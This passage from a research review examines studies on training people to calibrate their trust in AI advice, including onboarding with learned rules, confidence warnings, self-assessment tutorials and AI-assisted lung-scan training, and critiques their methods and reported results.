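The evidence that lower trust led people to under-use the AI is mixed. Trained participants who trusted the AI's predictions less rejected more of its correct advice, but the correlation was only 0.35. Training lowered trust in both miscalibrated AIs, yet it increased the rejection of correct advice only for the overconfident one. Warning people that the other AI was underconfident should have made them rely on it more. Distrust may have cancelled out this effect, but the experiment can't confirm that. The researchers' statistical analysis attributes the loss of accuracy to misuse (following wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting correct advice), but this is close to true by definition, since both lead to wrong answers.

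The wording of the warning may also have played a part. Its example of an overconfident AI showed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average score of 80% would get 60%, below their own accuracy of 65%, so they would sensibly keep their own answer. Subtracting 10 points gives 70%, which is a reason to follow the AI. But the example for the underconfident AI also had a 20-point gap, and people who added 20 points to its scores should have followed it more than they did.

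The people with and without training took part in separate experiments, so they weren't randomly assigned to training and may have differed in other ways. It's also unclear which part of the training lowered trust.

Li and Steyvers's participants were not warned that the AI was underconfident, but they learned to trust its answers even when its scores were low. Their task was easier, though, and they had to decide what the score meant on every trial, so they practised the correction instead of only being told about it.

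### Teaching rules about where the AI fails

Another kind of training teaches people which cases to leave to the AI. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding these cases automatically. An algorithm uses data on how people do a task alone and when they rely on the AI to look for groups of similar cases in which they should have relied on it more or less. A language model describes each group in words, such as "uncongested highways at night", and revises the description after seeing examples that the description wrongly includes or leaves out.

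Each rule becomes a short lesson. The learner judges one case from the group with the AI's help, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next they read the group's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI on such cases, and how accurate people and the AI are on them. They can also browse more examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons with online workers on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. They saw the AI's answer, a box around anything it had detected and its confidence score. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation but no score. Each group in the traffic-light task had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photos.

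| Who decided | Traffic lights, right answers | Exam questions, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, plus advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, advice on each case only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. That was the only reliable improvement over working with the AI without lessons. Everyone, including people who had no lessons, had first read a card with the AI's accuracy overall and on several kinds of photo. For example, it was right on 90% of photos with more than five traffic lights but 62% of those with one to four. So the lessons taught people something they didn't get from the card.

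It is less clear whether the rules themselves made the difference. Another group practised on cases chosen by a different algorithm and got the same feedback on individual cases, but no rules. They were right on 80.4% of the photos, not reliably different from either 77.2% or 82.6%, so some of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants and that its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people could already spot some of its weak answers. The skill gap also limits what a rule can add, because advice to ignore the AI helps only on questions where the user is more accurate, and those are scarce when the user trails by 20 points. On the traffic lights, the person and the AI were equally good overall, so there was more to gain from knowing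 when to rely on each.

Giving people advice on individual cases as well as the lessons had no added benefit, and people who got only the advice did somewhat worse on the exam questions than people without it. Reminding users of a rule when they make a decision doesn't necessarily help them apply it.

### Showing people an AI's limits

The warning about the city-photo AI lowered trust, but telling people about an AI's limits can also raise it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study, with hypotheses and plans published in advance, of 418 people in the UK who were not medical experts. Each person looked at an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, the AI showed a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a separate score for how reliable its prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the photo that had influenced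 its assessment.

Everyone read the same basic introduction. One group saw no further examples, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

Participants then rated each prediction for trust and trustworthiness and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. They didn't diagnose the lesions or find out which were malignant, so the study measured perceived accuracy but not reliance.

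People who had seen how easily the predictions could change trusted them more than people who had seen no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. They also gave higher estimates of accuracy. But their trust did not reliably differ from that of the groups that had seen only examples, so the disclosure of limits may not be what raised it. Whether the disclosure brought ratings closer to the AI's real performance depended on how the researchers measured that performance.

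The skin demonstration did not lower trust as the city-photo warning had, possibly because it showed the AI's limits on altered photos, and someone could reasonably conclude that the AI would do well on ordinary ones. The city-photo warning said that the scores people were about to see were wrong.

Ventura and colleagues also found that calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising when nobody learned the right answers. They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the training. The researchers had divided the lesions into five sets of 15. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, while the training explained only about 3% more. However, most of the AI performance measures differed between sets, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave the same rating every time. The trust ratings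 themselves are better evidence of how much people responded to what they saw, and the set explained only about 6% of the variation in them.

### Correcting people's view of themselves

People who overrate their own ability may ignore an AI that is better than they are. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people difficult four-option logic questions and advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. The researchers describe no confidence score. People answered alone, saw the advice and could then change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those whose estimate was correct.

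About half of the participants then did a tutorial with four more questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and, if they had been wrong, an explanation of why their choice was wrong and the other was right. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered another six questions with the AI.

The tutorial group's self-assessments improved. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their trust in the AI stayed the same. The effects on accuracy went in opposite directions:

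| Judgement of own score before the tutorial | People | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overrated themselves and harmed those who had underrated themselves, though not all the gains were statistically reliable. They suggest that the second group may have become too sure of themselves or lost trust in the AI after seeing it make mistakes.

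But luck could produce much of this pattern even if the tutorial had no effect. With only six questions, someone who is right 57% of the time, the average in this study, will often score 20 percentage points higher or lower by chance. Lucky people were more likely to have underestimated their score, and unlucky people to have overestimated it. Both groups' scores would tend to move back toward the average on the next six questions, as they did. Ruling this out would require comparing them with people who had misjudged themselves in the same way but had no tutorial. Among all participants, the researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy on the last six questions between those who had the tutorial and those who didn't.

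### Choosing the practice cases

The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but only a third of the others, so the tutorial made it look worse than it was. Any training that shows people rare errors has this problem. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a trainer picks ten cases, five of them mistakes. A user starts out expecting 90% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. If they count the practice cases like any others, they will leave the training expecting 70%. They will then need about 80 ordinary answers to get back to 90%, even if they are always told whether the AI was right.

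Easy practice cases cause the opposite error, because people leave the training expecting too much of the AI. A trainer could avoid both problems by telling people how the cases were chosen and how often the AI is right in normal use. People would then learn what the AI's mistakes look like from the cases and how common they are from its stated accuracy.

Practice with an AI's help can also make people seem more skilled than they are. *Tool and tutor?* (described next) cites research by Bastani and colleagues, which found that students who had received complete solutions to mathematics problems from a chatbot did worse once they lost access to it.

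### Learning the task with the AI's help

An AI can also be part of the training for the task itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tool and tutor?* with 336 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China, all new to reading lung scans. After an hour's lecture, the trainees took a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases on video. In one version of the workshop, an AI outlined the suspicious spot on each scan and showed the probability that it was malignant, along with measurements such as its volume. The other version covered the same cases without the AI.

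The trainees then judged 30 new scans as benign or malignant and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Half of each workshop group had the AI's help, and they knew it was sometimes wrong. The AI alone got 25 of the 30 right (83%).

| AI help | Right answers | Gap between own confidence and accuracy | Right answers by majority vote of three trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 13.6 points | 70.5% |
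| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 10.2 points | 73.3% |
| On the 30 scans only | 75.5% | 7.6 points | 82.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 6.2 points | 88.8% |

When working without the AI, trainees who had seen it in the workshop were 3 points more accurate than those who had never seen it. The workshop helped more, by about 6 points, when trainees also had the AI for the 30 scans.

That larger gain came from rejecting good advice less often. When the AI was right, trainees who had seen it in the workshop disagreed with it 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. When it was wrong, both groups disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time. If agreement is counted as acceptance, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4 for trainees who had seen the AI in the workshop and 1.2 for the others. So the workshop made trainees better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, not just more willing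 to follow them.

He, Li and colleagues also report that the workshop helped trainees overrule the AI when it was wrong, but that result depends on a changed definition of an AI error. They treated the AI as calling a scan malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%, which raised the number of errors from 5 to 13. The added errors are malignant scans that the AI had rated between 50% and 95%. A trainee who called one of these malignant was agreeing with the AI's probability, so this doesn't show that they could spot its mistakes.

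The experiment can't show whether trainees learned how far to trust the AI's probabilities or just learned more about lungs. Either would help them recognize good advice. Even with both kinds of help, the average trainee was slightly less accurate than the AI alone, although a majority vote of three trainees was more accurate than the AI.

### How long training lasts

These studies tested people soon after their training, so they don't show what remains after a week or a month. The lung-scan study came closest in its second experiment, with 240 trainees. One group had the AI's help on the first 15 scans but not on the last 15. On those last 15, they did better than trainees who had never had the AI. The learning outlasted the help, but the experiment doesn't show by how long. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found benefits months after calibration training, but they trained people to judge their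 own answers, not an AI's.

How long the effects of training last probably depends on whether users see outcomes afterward. If a user learns by the delta rule at a rate of 0.03 and sees every outcome, their initial belief will have only about 5% of the weight in their current belief after 100 answers. For this user, training matters mainly at the start, when it can prevent early mistakes and keep the user from giving up on a good AI. A user who never sees outcomes has little besides the training to rely on, and will keep any wrong idea it gave them. If the developer later updates the AI, even accurate training can become misleading, and the user will need to be trained again.
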